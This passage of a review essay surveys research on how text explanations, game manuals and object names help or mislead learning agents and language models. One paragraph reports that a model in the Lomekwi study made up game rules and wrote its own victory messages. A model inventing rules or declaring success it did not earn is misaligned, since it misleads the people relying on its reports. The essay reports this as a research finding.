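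This is strong evidence that text can determine which abstraction an agent forms. But nothing in the training world made shape a better answer than colour, so we can't say the agents learned the true cause of the reward. The researchers chose a feature and conveyed it to the agents through the text. An explanation that singled out a useless feature might steer an agent just as effectively.

### Learning to run an experiment

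In the most demanding tasks, the agent had to discover a cause it could not observe. Each episode had four trials, and a single feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the correct choice in all of them. In each of the first three trials, the agent had a magic wand that could change one feature of one object. In the last trial it had no wand, and one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. A correct choice earned 1 point in each early trial and 10 in the last, so the agent could score more by using the early trials to gather information.

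Suppose the agent earns points only for picking up an object with a unique shape. It changes one object's colour, picks up that object and gets nothing. The same happens with texture. Then it changes an object's shape, picks up that object and earns a point, so in the last trial it should pick the object with the unique shape. In harder episodes, the objects start in pairs, such as two red and two blue. Turning a red object blue leaves the other red one unique, so the agent has to change one object and pick up another.

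Agents trained with explanations succeeded 96.9% of the time on the easy episodes and 90.5% on the hard ones. Agents trained without them scored 24.0% and 24.6%, about chance. The explanations named the relevant feature during training, but the policy never received them as input, so the agents had to discover that feature with the wand. They learned a method for finding a cause that changed from episode to episode. This comes closer to structural knowledge than anything in the caption or instruction studies, although the agents used the method only on the same three features with the same wand.

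### Mismatched and uninformative explanations

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether predicting structured text helps a network learn regardless of what the text is about. They drew explanations at random from all those possible in any room, and these did not help in any experiment. This agrees with Tam and colleagues' finding that shuffled captions ruined exploration on the harder tasks.

A subtler control showed that the timing of an explanation mattered as well as its truth. On about 10% of steps, the program gave an explanation picked at random from those that could occur in that room, regardless of what the agent was doing. Agents eventually did almost as well on the basic task as with proper explanations, but took much longer. They failed to learn the experiment tasks.

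Extra information didn't explain the gain either. All the agents in the main two-dimensional task also had to reconstruct the image they saw, which is far more to predict than a short sentence, but those without explanations still did badly. Neither practice at finding objects by a named property, such as "red", nor receiving explanations as input helped with the odd-one-out task. When agents both received and predicted explanations, the benefit of predicting them shrank, presumably because the network could copy the sentence instead of working it out.

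The agents began with no knowledge of English or any other language. The program used a single word or hyphenated phrase for each feature value, so consistently renaming the words should make no difference, as with L-AMIGo's messages. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predictions without language could also work if they highlighted the same features. Their results show the value of a well-chosen teaching signal from a program that has access to the answer, but provide little evidence about pretrained knowledge. They also note that people can learn from a single explanation, while their agents needed many similar ones.

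### RTFM: a new set of rules in every game

Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned from text and then acted without it, whereas an agent given a manual has to read it in order to act. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduces a game called Read to Fight Monsters, in which a program generates new rules for every episode and states them in a short document.

In one episode, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. According to the document, goblins belong to that team, and fanatical weapons defeat fire monsters. The room contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The agent has to work out that the goblin is its target and the sword is the right weapon, then fetch the sword and attack. It loses if it fights the bat or uses the hammer against the goblin. In the next episode, goblins may belong to another team and fanatical weapons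 may work only against poison monsters, so ordinary knowledge of goblins doesn't help the agent.

Zhong and colleagues tested agents on assignments of monsters, teams and weapons that had not occurred in training. In the simplest version, with a 6×6 grid and monsters that stood still, their reading network won 83% of these new games, compared with 84% in training. A network that combined text and grid less thoroughly won 49%, about what an agent gets by picking up a random weapon and attacking the right monster.

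Performance fell in the full version, which had moving monsters, several monsters per team and more varied wording. Agents trained on a 10×10 grid won 61% of their training games but 43% of games with new rules. Agents trained on a smaller grid won 55% of new games on both grid sizes. Results varied widely between runs, but human players could solve the game consistently.

The manual saves the agent from having to discover the rules of each new game by losing, but learning to read it took a lot of training. Agents that started on the full 6×6 version won only 23% of their training games. Agents that worked up to it through four stages of increasing difficulty won 65%, but this took 250 million steps in total. The basic plan of fetching a weapon and then fighting was the same in every game, so the agents could learn it by trial and error and needed the manual only for the details that changed.

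A simpler version used letters, with rules such as "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a". Agents again handled new rules, and when some of the letters were also new, previously trained agents learned faster than agents starting from scratch. Letters have no everyday meaning that could favour one rule over another, so the agents must have learned how to use statements of the form "x beats y".

### Messenger: an enemy in one game, a courier in the next

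In RTFM, the word "goblin" appears both in the manual and on the grid, so the agent can match them directly. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) removes this match in a game called Messenger, where the grid contains symbols unrelated to the words and the agent must learn from rewards alone that a certain symbol is a mage.

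The agent has to collect a message and take it to a goal without touching an enemy. Collecting the message earns 0.5 and delivering it earns 1. Touching the enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, ends the game with −1. The manual describes who has which role, as in these two invented games:

| Character or object | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mage | Enemy | Has the message |
| Orb | Has the message | Goal |
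| Sword | Goal | Enemy |

The two games can look identical, with everything starting in the same place and moving the same way. Walking to the mage loses Game 1 at once, but in Game 2, walking to the mage and then to the orb earns the full reward of 1.5. If every assignment of roles were equally likely, an agent without the manual would win only one game in six, even if it knew the rules and moved perfectly.

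Hanjie and colleagues kept some assignments out of training. If the mage has the message in a test game, it never had it in a training game. An agent that has learned habits such as "avoid the mage" will therefore do badly.

Their network, EMMA, handles this by replacing each entity on the grid with a summary of the sentence about it. It turns the entity's symbol into a list of numbers q, and each sentence j into two lists, kⱼ for matching and vⱼ for content. It then computes

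x = Σⱼ γⱼ·vⱼ, where γⱼ = e^(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ e^(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists and x is what the policy receives in place of the symbol. If the matching scores q·kⱼ/√d for three sentences are 4, 1 and 1, the weights γⱼ are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so x comes almost entirely from the best-matching sentence. The policy can then learn how to deal with enemies, messages and goals in general, whichever symbols play those roles, which is a form of abstraction.

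The test had three stages. Only the agent moved in stage 1, and other entities also moved in stage 2. In stage 3, the grid contained pairs of identical symbols with different roles, such as a chasing mage that was an enemy and a fleeing mage that was the goal. The table shows the percentage of test games won.

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM's reading network, adapted to Messenger | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
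| Matching by how often words and symbols occur together | 66 | 41 | 2.7 |
| EMMA | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| EMMA with each sentence already matched to its entity | 97 | 87 | 80 |

RTFM's network won 98% of its training games in stage 1 and 94% in stage 2. It had the manual throughout, but apparently memorised the training assignments instead of learning to read. We therefore can't tell from high training scores whether an agent uses the text, only from its results in games with new assignments.

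EMMA most likely failed in stage 3 because it couldn't use movement to tell the two mages apart. When the researchers gave the network the correct match between sentences and entities, it won 80% of games, close to the 84% that human experts won, so it could act on the information. It didn't master telling the mages apart in training either, where it won only 22% of stage 3 games.

Four years later, *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) gave the matching step direct information about movement. At every step of the game, the program multiplies the direction from the agent to an entity by the entity's direction of movement. The result is 1 if the entity is moving straight away from the agent and −1 if it is heading straight for it. The network also learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined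 games, as DLLM did.

This agent won all the test games in stage 1, only 51.6% in stage 2, and 35% in stage 3. Every stage 2 training game had one entity that chased, one that fled and one that stayed put, while test games could have other mixtures, such as three chasers. The agent won 96.6% of games that had new roles but kept the training mixture of movements. It had learned to read new roles but still depended on that mixture, which the manual did not specify. EMMA made little use of movement, which may be why it did better in stage 2.

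Nguyen and Lee also tested Dynalang, the language-reading world model from the DLLM comparison, and it won almost no test games. They suspect it fails because it lacks an explicit mechanism for linking sentences to entities.

### Is the manual a table in disguise?

One could object that these texts are hardly language. RTFM's documents come from 10 templates for each type of rule, and every monster has exactly one name. A table of monsters, teams and weapons could hold the same information. On this view, the agent has learned to look things up in a specification that happens to be in English. The same objection applies to the explanations of Lampinen and colleagues.

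Messenger partly answers it. Hanjie and colleagues collected 5,316 descriptions by paying people to write paraphrases. A plane might be a "jet", a "flying machine" or an "airliner", some descriptions ran over two sentences, and typing errors such as "plan" for "plane" stayed in. Test manuals used human-written descriptions that did not appear in training, so EMMA had to handle new roles and new wording at once to reach its 85%. In a test with synonyms that did not appear in training, EMMA still won 75% of stage 2 games, while the method based on word counts won 8.5%, but this test used templates.

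One baseline received a list of which symbol had which role instead of a manual. It won 89% of training games in stage 1 but only 18% of test games, so it too had memorised assignments. Because the baseline lacked EMMA's matching step, this result doesn't show that text is better than symbols. It suggests that learning to apply a description to new cases is hard in either format.

The results with human-written text show that an agent can extract a specification from untidy prose, but not that it can learn anything a table couldn't express, because the writers were paraphrasing prompts about twelve entities, three roles and three kinds of movement.

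EMMA also struggled to infer roles that the manual did not state directly. Each stage 2 game has exactly one enemy, one message and one goal, so two sentences of the manual are enough to work out the third role. Yet when the researchers deleted one sentence, EMMA's success rate fell to 33%. Manuals with a negated sentence, such as one stating that the mage is not the message, require similar reasoning. Even after training with such sentences, EMMA won only 59% of stage 2 test games, with very large differences between runs.

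### What pretrained language adds

Messenger also shows how an agent can combine knowledge from a manual with knowledge from pretraining. EMMA reads its manuals through BERT, a pretrained language model that stays fixed during training. Hanjie and colleagues found this critical because people refer to the same entity in so many ways. Pretraining supplied the knowledge that a jet and an airliner are much the same thing, but EMMA could learn only from the manual that the plane was the enemy in this game.

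That division of labour is useful, but it supports only a modest version of the claim about pretrained structure. BERT supplied knowledge of which words mean similar things, but the experiment did not test whether it also supplied knowledge of causes or of how tasks fit together. Shanahan and Mitchell use the term "transfer gap" for the distance between the situations where an agent acquires a concept and those where it applies it. The gap is narrow in RTFM and Messenger because, although the assignments are new, the agent already knows from training what an enemy or a weapon is for.

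Newer agents often start with a language model that can read and reason, which makes the two sources harder to separate. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), for example, had a model write a program that simulates a simplified RTFM with one fixed manual. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a language agent tries alternatives to an expert's action, observes what happens, writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and then trains on these explanations. The explanations depend on both the observed results and the model's prior knowledge, whereas Lampinen and colleagues relied on a program that had access to the right answer. No later study appears to have repeated their mismatched-explanation controls with such agents.

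Good advice does not always help a pretrained language model. *Language and Experience* (2025) compared how people, a computational model that learns from both play and advice, and a language model alone performed on a set of video games. With advice written by other people, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the computational model. The language model alone did not learn significantly better with advice, and solved the first level in only 3 of 10 games. Advice helped least in games that mainly required motor skills.

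The same study shows the risk of trusting text. In one game, a human player and the computational model each received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided the blocks for the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average, so during that time neither could learn from experience that the warning was false. RTFM's manual is always accurate, so agents never have a reason to check it. Messenger's stage 3 manuals each include one false description of the enemy, but the agent can reject it because nothing on the grid matches both the name and the movement in the description.

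*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests language agents on newly designed text games whose novel or counterintuitive rules they must discover through play. Agents could learn better by keeping complete records of actions and results than by summarising them as rules or strategies. A rule an agent writes for itself can be wrong or omit details it later needs, and the full record gives the agent a chance to notice.

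## What happens when familiar names are removed?

Unlike RTFM and Messenger, which keep familiar names and change the rules from game to game, a renaming test changes only the names or pictures. It is most informative for people and pretrained language models because they have prior knowledge that renaming can stop them from using, while agents that learn every word from scratch do not.

### People in a game with changed pictures

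In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured what people lose when familiar cues are removed. They built a platform game in which a small figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and pink monsters. The only reward comes at the door, and touching a monster or a spike restarts the game.

The researchers recruited 120 new players for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They told the players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them what the goal was. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

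| What the version changed | Minutes | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appeared as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
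| Objects appeared as plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues about objects disappeared together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Many players gave up on the last version until the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, so 20 minutes may understate how hard it was. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, increased the time to only about 3 minutes. Misleading pictures, such as ice creams in place of spikes, slowed players more than plain blocks did, increasing the time to 6.1 minutes.

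The pictures appear to have let players work out, before trying anything, that they needed to get the key before going to the door. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key first. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did, and those who had the key took longer to reach the door, even as a share of their total playing time.

### Which knowledge mattered most?

Dubey and colleagues rank the idea of an object first. Players expect anything that stands out from the background to be worth visiting, so they treat every visible object as a possible subgoal. The expectation that similar-looking things behave alike comes second, followed by the meaning of particular pictures and the ability to see where one can walk or climb. Infants acquire this knowledge in roughly the same order, starting with a basic idea of objects at about two months.

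The ranking is less certain than it looks from the times, because some versions build on others. The version with decoys also used plain blocks, so its 7.7 minutes include the time added by losing the pictures' meaning. Removing that meaning added 2.5 minutes to the original 1.8, and hiding the objects among decoys added another 3.4, so objects matter more if one counts added minutes. Meaning matters more if one compares ratios, because removing it made the game take 2.4 times as long, while adding the decoys multiplied the time by only 1.8. The experiment shows that both kinds of knowledge matter a lot, but it doesn't settle which matters more.

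Another possibility is that the changed versions were harder to see. To check, the researchers trained a reinforcement-learning agent with a curiosity reward on similar versions of a smaller game, since the full game was too hard for it. The agent had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. It took about as long as on the original game when the meaningful pictures, the recognisable objects or the visible paths were removed. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to its image-processing network. Such networks respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, so the agent had a built-in expectation of similarity. The averages include only successful runs, so they would not show whether a version made the agent fail more often.

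In another small game, forty people needed about 3,000 actions to finish, and another forty needed about 6,500 when new textures hid what everything was. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases. Without familiar pictures, people were still about 600 times more efficient than the agent, so most of their advantage must have come from other things they knew.

Some of that knowledge would be useful in almost any world, such as expecting distinct objects to matter and unsupported things to fall. Some of it comes from playing other games. Dubey and colleagues mention the habit of moving up and to the right, but they did not test its effect. Moving that way usually means progress in a platform game because people design the games like that, so the habit would be useless anywhere else.

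Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In a simple game with a robot and a princess, 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much as they did.

### Text games without readable text

Text adventure games describe each situation in words and accept commands such as "open trap". A person would struggle to play if every description and command were replaced with a meaningless number. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) tested whether a reinforcement-learning agent would struggle too.

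Their agent, DRRN, estimates how much reward each command a will lead to after each description o:

Q(o, a) = g(f(o), h(a))

Here f and h turn the texts into lists of numbers, and g combines the lists into an estimate. The agent learns all three from the rewards in the game. The hashed version replaces f and h with a fixed procedure. A hash function converts each text into a whole number, which determines a list of random numbers. The same text always produces the same list, but changing a single word produces an unrelated one. This is an identifier control, like the one Mu and colleagues ran on captions a year later.

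Yao and colleagues trained agents on 12 games for 100,000 steps, with three runs per game. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the points available. The final score is the average over the last 100 episodes, and the best score is the highest the agent reached during training.

| What the agent received | Final score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 21% | 38% |
| Name of the current location, with commands in words | 12% | 35% |
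| Hashed descriptions and commands | 25% | 39% |
| Full text, with extra training to keep its content | 23% | 40% |

The hashed agent finished with a lower score than the ordinary agent in only one game, Zork I, where it scored 35.5 compared with 39.4. In Pentari, it scored 51.9 compared with 26.5. With three runs per game, small differences mean little, but the agent didn't need readable text to reach its usual score.

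The agent still needed to tell situations apart. In Zork I, the player moves a rug in the living room and finds a trap door underneath. An agent that receives only the location name sees "Living Room" both before and after, although the best command has changed. Agents with this restriction reached nearly the same maximum scores as the others but couldn't repeat them reliably. Hashing keeps the descriptions from before and after the move distinct, so the agent can learn a different command for each.

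The tests allowed this kind of memorising because each agent trained and played in the same game, and most games respond to the same commands in the same way every time. The researchers also gave agents a list of the commands that would work at each moment, as is common practice. In a single trial with more randomness, the ordinary and hashed agents again scored about the same, at around 17%.

A good score in this setup is therefore not evidence that an agent uses the meaning of the text. The scores were also low, and even the hashed agents earned only a quarter of the available points, so they had memorised how to play part of each game. Yao and colleagues recommend testing agents on games they haven't trained on and making them produce their own commands.

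The ordinary agent had no earlier knowledge of English to lose, because f and h learned only from the game's rewards. Hashing removed the overlap between similar sentences, but the agent apparently wasn't using that overlap well. The result therefore doesn't show that language is useless in these games.

A transfer test supports this reading. Yao and colleagues kept the text networks from agents trained on Zork I and retrained the rest of each agent on Zork III, a similar game with a maximum score of 7. The ordinary agent's text networks were less useful than random codes, which led to a score of about 0.3. The version with extra training had also learned to identify the command that came between two successive descriptions. Its networks led to a score of about 1 after 10,000 steps, while agents that started from scratch on Zork III reached only about 0.4 after 100,000. Language helped in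 a new game once training had made the networks preserve the text's meaning, though the test covered only one pair of closely related games.

### Writing the rules of a world from ten recordings

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports a renaming test of Pinductor, a method in which a pretrained language model writes a world model as a computer program. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state. In the paper's MiniGrid tasks, it sees a three-by-three square of cells.

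Pinductor works in five steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, ten recorded attempts and a code template.
2. It writes four functions, which specify how an episode may start, what each action changes, what the agent then sees, and when it earns a reward.
3. A testing program imagines ten possible hidden states, applies the recorded actions to them using the model's code, and compares the predicted views with the recorded ones.
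4. The language model receives the score and a list of errors, and writes improved versions.
5. A planning program uses one of the best versions to choose actions. The agent plays three episodes, and each one provides data for further corrections.

In step 3, each imagined state gets a weight that depends on how well its predicted view fits:

w = e^(−d/0.2), where d = −3·ln(p) + D + C

Here p is the share of visible cells that match, excluding the agent's own cell. D is 1 if the predicted direction is wrong and 0 otherwise, and C is defined the same way for the object the agent is carrying. A perfect match has weight 1. If one of the eight cells is wrong, d is about 0.40 and the weight falls to 0.14. If all the cells match but the program failed to record that the agent picked up a key, the weight is 0.007. The testing program can therefore detect a faulty rule without access to the true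 state.

After three episodes of play, Pinductor won between 53% and 100% of test episodes across five MiniGrid tasks. Its average reward was similar to that of POMDP Coder, an earlier method that also has a language model write the rules but shows it the complete hidden states in the recordings. DreamerV3 received the same ten recordings and then played 1,000 episodes. Its average reward was higher than Pinductor's on Unlock, a key-and-door task (0.62 compared with 0.36), and lower on Lava, where the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava (0.26 compared with 0.59). Pinductor was much more sample-efficient, but DreamerV3 had no description of the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of pretrained knowledge.

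### Renaming the objects in MiniGrid

Six and colleagues then replaced the meaningful names of environments and objects with less informative labels, and Pinductor's reward fell across the environments. The researchers conclude that the language model uses familiar names both to form its first hypotheses and to improve them.

POMDP Coder lost less performance, and in some environments it did better with the abstract labels. One possible explanation is that its recordings contain complete states, which make names less necessary. If a recording shows the whole grid before and after each action, the model can detect that an object disappears when the agent picks it up, whatever the object is called. Pinductor's recordings show only the nearest cells, so the model has to infer more, and familiar names make that easier.

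Six and colleagues also suggest that removing a suggestive name can remove a false assumption. Their appendix includes an example of how such an assumption arises, though from a run with the ordinary names. The task description mentioned a "wall of lava", and the model wrote code in which lava blocks the agent's way, as a wall would. In the game, the agent can step into the lava, which ends the episode. The model corrected the rule after receiving recorded states in which an agent entered the lava. With a neutral label, it would have had less reason to make the mistake.

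The third explanation is chance. Each average comes from ten runs and has a wide confidence interval, so some of the apparent improvements may be noise.

A separate experiment withheld the task description instead of changing the names. Pinductor's reward fell from 0.59 to zero on Lava and from 0.43 to 0.13 on Four rooms, where the agent has to find doorways between rooms. On Unlock it fell only from 0.36 to 0.24. These results rest on nine episodes per task. The missing description included facts about the layout, such as the gap in the lava, that general knowledge could not supply. The standard code template lists object types such as "key" and "locked door", which may be why reward fell less on Unlock.

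On Block, a task about stacking numbered blocks, the wording of the task mattered more than the names in the code. The researchers asked the language model for a single program and checked its rules for every possible state and action. With the normal prompt, 36% of 50 programs were completely correct. With generic names for the code's classes, 55% of 20 programs were correct, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the task description with a neutral sentence, only 30% of ten programs ran, and 10% were correct. A renaming test can therefore show no loss only because it changed names that the model wasn't relying on.

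### Did the model recognise the benchmark?

In the renaming test, the model's answers mentioned MiniGrid by name in 48 of 50 runs with Pinductor and 35 of 50 with POMDP Coder. MiniGrid has been public since 2018, so the model's training data may have included its code and task descriptions. If the model recognised the benchmark, it could have inferred what the new labels stood for. The fall in reward would then understate how much it relied on prior knowledge.

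Six and colleagues caution that this count records only mentions, and a model can mention MiniGrid without using what it knows about it. The mentions may not even show recognition, because the standard code template contains names such as "MinigridState". The paper doesn't specify whether the renaming test removed these names. If it didn't, the model might only have been repeating a word from its prompt.

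To find out how much the model recalled and how much it learned, the researchers compared the full method with a version that used the model's first program without corrections. They also checked whether the first programs had the right rules for movement, views and rewards.

| Task | Wins with the first program | Wins with the full method | First programs with the right rules |
|---|---|---|---|
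| Corners | 14% | 83% | 42 of 49 |
| Four rooms | 5% | 80% | 40 of 49 |
| Lava | 8% | 83% | 5 of 50 |
| Unlock | 11% | 53% | 5 of 46 |

Six and colleagues cite the improvement in wins on Lava and Four rooms as evidence that the data matters and the model isn't simply recalling the environments. The last column supports this for Lava but not for Four rooms. On Four rooms, more than 80% of the first programs already had exactly the right rules, so recall could still explain them. The corrections there mostly improved something other than the rules, perhaps the function for starting positions, which the check did not cover. On Lava and Unlock, the first programs were usually wrong, so a perfect memory of MiniGrid can't explain Pinductor's success.

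Block provides a cleaner test in one respect, because the researchers wrote this version themselves. Neither the description nor the recordings indicated what happens when the gripper moves past the end of the row. Before the agent had played any episodes, the model's program correctly kept the gripper in place in eight of ten runs and moved it round to the opposite end in the other two. Six and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have favoured the more common convention. The guess mattered because every episode with the wrong rule earned nothing.

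### Finding the key without its name

Renamed objects still behave as before. In a further experiment, Six and colleagues tested how much a language model can work out from behaviour alone. They showed it sequences of actions and views from the same recordings, with numbers in place of object names and no description, rewards or signs that an episode had ended. They asked it to describe the structure of each environment.

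On Unlock, the model worked out the roles of the key and the door in most runs. In one answer, it identified object 7 as "a key or carriable object" and objects 6 and 4 as a closed and an open door. The clue was that one action changed a 6 into a 4 without moving the agent. In every run on Block, the model also identified the blocks, the stacks, and the pick-up and put-down actions.

Other tasks gave the model less information. It never identified lava as dangerous, which makes sense because the data didn't show that stepping into lava ends the episode. It never recognised MineSweeper, and once guessed that it was a card-matching game. Telling the model the code's original class names made no measurable difference in any environment.

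These answers are close to what the "dax" and "blicket" example required. A model with a general idea of tools and barriers should be able to recognise a key by its effect on a door, and this one usually did. But MiniGrid's key-and-door tasks are well known, so the model might only have recognised a familiar pattern of numbers. Six and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on Block to show that the model wasn't recalling the answer. Even Block is only partly new, because it is a variant of Blocks World, a classic AI problem. The experiment also used only three samples of recordings per environment, and people judged the answers by reading them.

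### When the new labels cause the failure

New labels can themselves cause problems, so a fall in reward after renaming may not be a sign of lost knowledge, though it is usually taken as one. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) compares three kinds of replacement label in a game about discovering a tool. The labels were meant to keep language models from relying on what they had read. In Minecraft, for example, a model that already knows that zombies drop rotten flesh doesn't need to discover it.

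The player must open a set of locked doors within a limited number of actions. Examining a door produces a random door's key and a shard. The player can keep examining doors until every key has appeared, or combine the right two types of shard into a machine that produces the key for any door. The program draws new labels for the doors, keys, shards and machine in every episode.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on identical worlds, with 40 episodes for each kind of label.

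| Kind of label | Example | Episodes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand | 24 of 40 |
| Random letters and digits | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 |

With random strings, the model failed because it mixed up the labels. It lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist. Losing its knowledge of keys and doors can't explain these errors, because the single letters were just as uninformative. The game also requires little insight. The researchers calculated that a player who ignored the machine and only collected keys would find all of them in time in about 81% of games with ten doors.

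Nonsense words caused a different problem. They sounded like names from a fantasy game, and the model began to invent rules to go with them. In one episode, it made up a hint that began "THREE AS ONE", then a sphere that could reset the vault and a weapon for destroying a magical ward. It also wrote its own victory messages.

This wouldn't have been visible from the success rates alone, since 24 and 26 out of 40 are too close to distinguish. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues found the invented rules by reading the model's transcripts. They describe the episode as representative but don't report how often the model invented rules. They chose single letters for their other experiments. They didn't test the ordinary names, so the comparison can't show how much familiar names would have helped.

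The relabelling was also incomplete. The opening message still described the setting as a sealed vault with locked doors, and the available actions included combining objects and using an object on a door. A model could get a good idea of the game from those words even if the key was renamed.

This kind of confusion might account for part of Pinductor's loss but is unlikely to account for all of it, because POMDP Coder used the same language model in the same renaming test and lost less. However, the two methods use different prompts. Pinductor's are longer and contain more diagnostic information, so unfamiliar labels might be harder to follow in them.

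Dubey and colleagues could check for this kind of problem with an agent that had no prior knowledge. That check isn't possible with a pretrained language model, but researchers could instead keep the new labels and give the model a glossary, with entries such as "a dax is a key". If performance recovered, the model had been missing the knowledge that the familiar names provide. If it stayed low, the labels themselves were probably too hard to handle. None of these four studies reports such a test.

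## What happens when names point the wrong way?

Replacing "key" with "dax" removes what the name told an agent about the object. If a useless object is called "key", the agent starts with a false belief that it has to unlearn, and it may do worse than an agent that started with no belief. How much worse depends on how confident it is in the false belief and whether it keeps collecting evidence.

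A Beta distribution is a simple way to describe such a belief. An agent with a Beta(8,2) belief that an option pays behaves as if it had already seen the option pay 8 times and fail twice, so it estimates the success rate at 8/10 = 0.8. Suppose the true rate is 0.2. After n tries, the agent will on average have seen 0.2n new successes, which makes its expected estimate

(8 + 0.2n) / (10 + n)

The agent's estimate starts at 0.8 and falls below one half only after more than 10 tries. With a Beta(80,20) belief, the estimate also starts at 0.8 but takes more than 100 tries to fall below one half. For an agent with no preference, Beta(1,1), it falls below one half after a single try on average.

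An agent that overestimates a bad option will test it, but underestimating a good option can be a permanent mistake because the agent may never try it. Suppose a second option gives a reward 80% of the time but the agent holds a Beta(2,8) belief about it, and a third gives a reward half the time, as the agent correctly expects. An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate will start with the bad one, give it up after about ten tries, and move to the third. It may never try the best option, whose estimate stays at 0.2. ELLM's agents were in a similar position with the wooden pickaxe, which the language model never suggested.

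### Three options and ten choices

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models a problem of almost this form. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. The main version has three options that always give 75, 50 and 25 points, and the model makes ten choices. Before each choice, the prompt lists how often the model has picked each option and the average reward it received from that option.

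The experiment changes only the labels, which are of four kinds:

- Rank labels, such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward".
- World-knowledge labels, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing a field.
- Sentiment labels, such as "phenomenal" and "repulsive".
- Neutral labels, which are random strings such as "f4tjo5".

With helpful labels, the option with a reward of 75 has the best-sounding name. With misleading labels, the best and worst options swap names. The researchers ran each condition ten times with each of three models, in an abstract bandit setting, on the farm, and in a shop that recommends clothes for the weather.

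Regret here is the reward a player loses by not always choosing the best option, divided by the largest possible loss. That loss is 50 points on each of ten choices, so 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. A player who tries each option once and then stays with the best loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points, a regret of 75/500 = 0.15. UCB1, a classical rule that favours rarely tried options and does not use the labels, also has a regret of 0.15.

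| Setting and labels | Model | Helpful | Misleading | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, rank | Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Bandit, rank | OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Bandit, rank | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Farm, world knowledge | Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Farm, world knowledge | OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Farm, world knowledge | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
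| Clothing, world knowledge | Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Clothing, world knowledge | OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Clothing, world knowledge | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

In the bandit setting, helpful rank labels reduced Qwen's regret by 0.16 compared with neutral ones, and misleading labels increased it by 0.63. The benefit was smaller than the harm partly because an agent needs few tries to search three options, so good advice can't save many. It can save far more in the twelve-step chain from the first section, where blind search takes millions of tries.

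The models' mistake is more understandable than it looks from these figures. A model that picks "Highest Reward" and receives 25 points cannot tell that 25 is low until it tries another option, and Qwen tried only 1.7 of the three options on average. The Beta agent has an easier task because it starts with the information that each option either gives a reward or doesn't.

Gemini usually tried everything within a few turns, so labels made little difference to it except in the clothing shop. In one run, the customer lived in a cold climate, but the rewards were 75 for the tank top, 50 for the midweight T-shirt and 25 for the flannel shirt. Gemini never tried the tank top, which its output described as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. After five rounds with the T-shirt, it went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that the shirt's true average might be higher than its two low results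 so far. As in the Beta example, the underestimated option went untested.

Gemini's better results may not come from a better model, because Austin and colleagues let it reason at any length but limited the other two models to 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words. With five options, Gemini's regret in the bandit setting under misleading rank labels rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the options. OLMo explored badly even with neutral labels in two of the settings, so only part of its regret there comes from the names. Austin and colleagues also caution that ten runs per condition are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

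### Negative rewards and warnings

The researchers repeated the experiment after subtracting 100 from each reward, which made the rewards −25, −50 and −75 but left the problem mathematically the same. Yet in the bandit setting with misleading rank labels, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 and OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.28. Qwen also lost its advantage from helpful labels, and its regret with them rose from 0.00 to 0.15.

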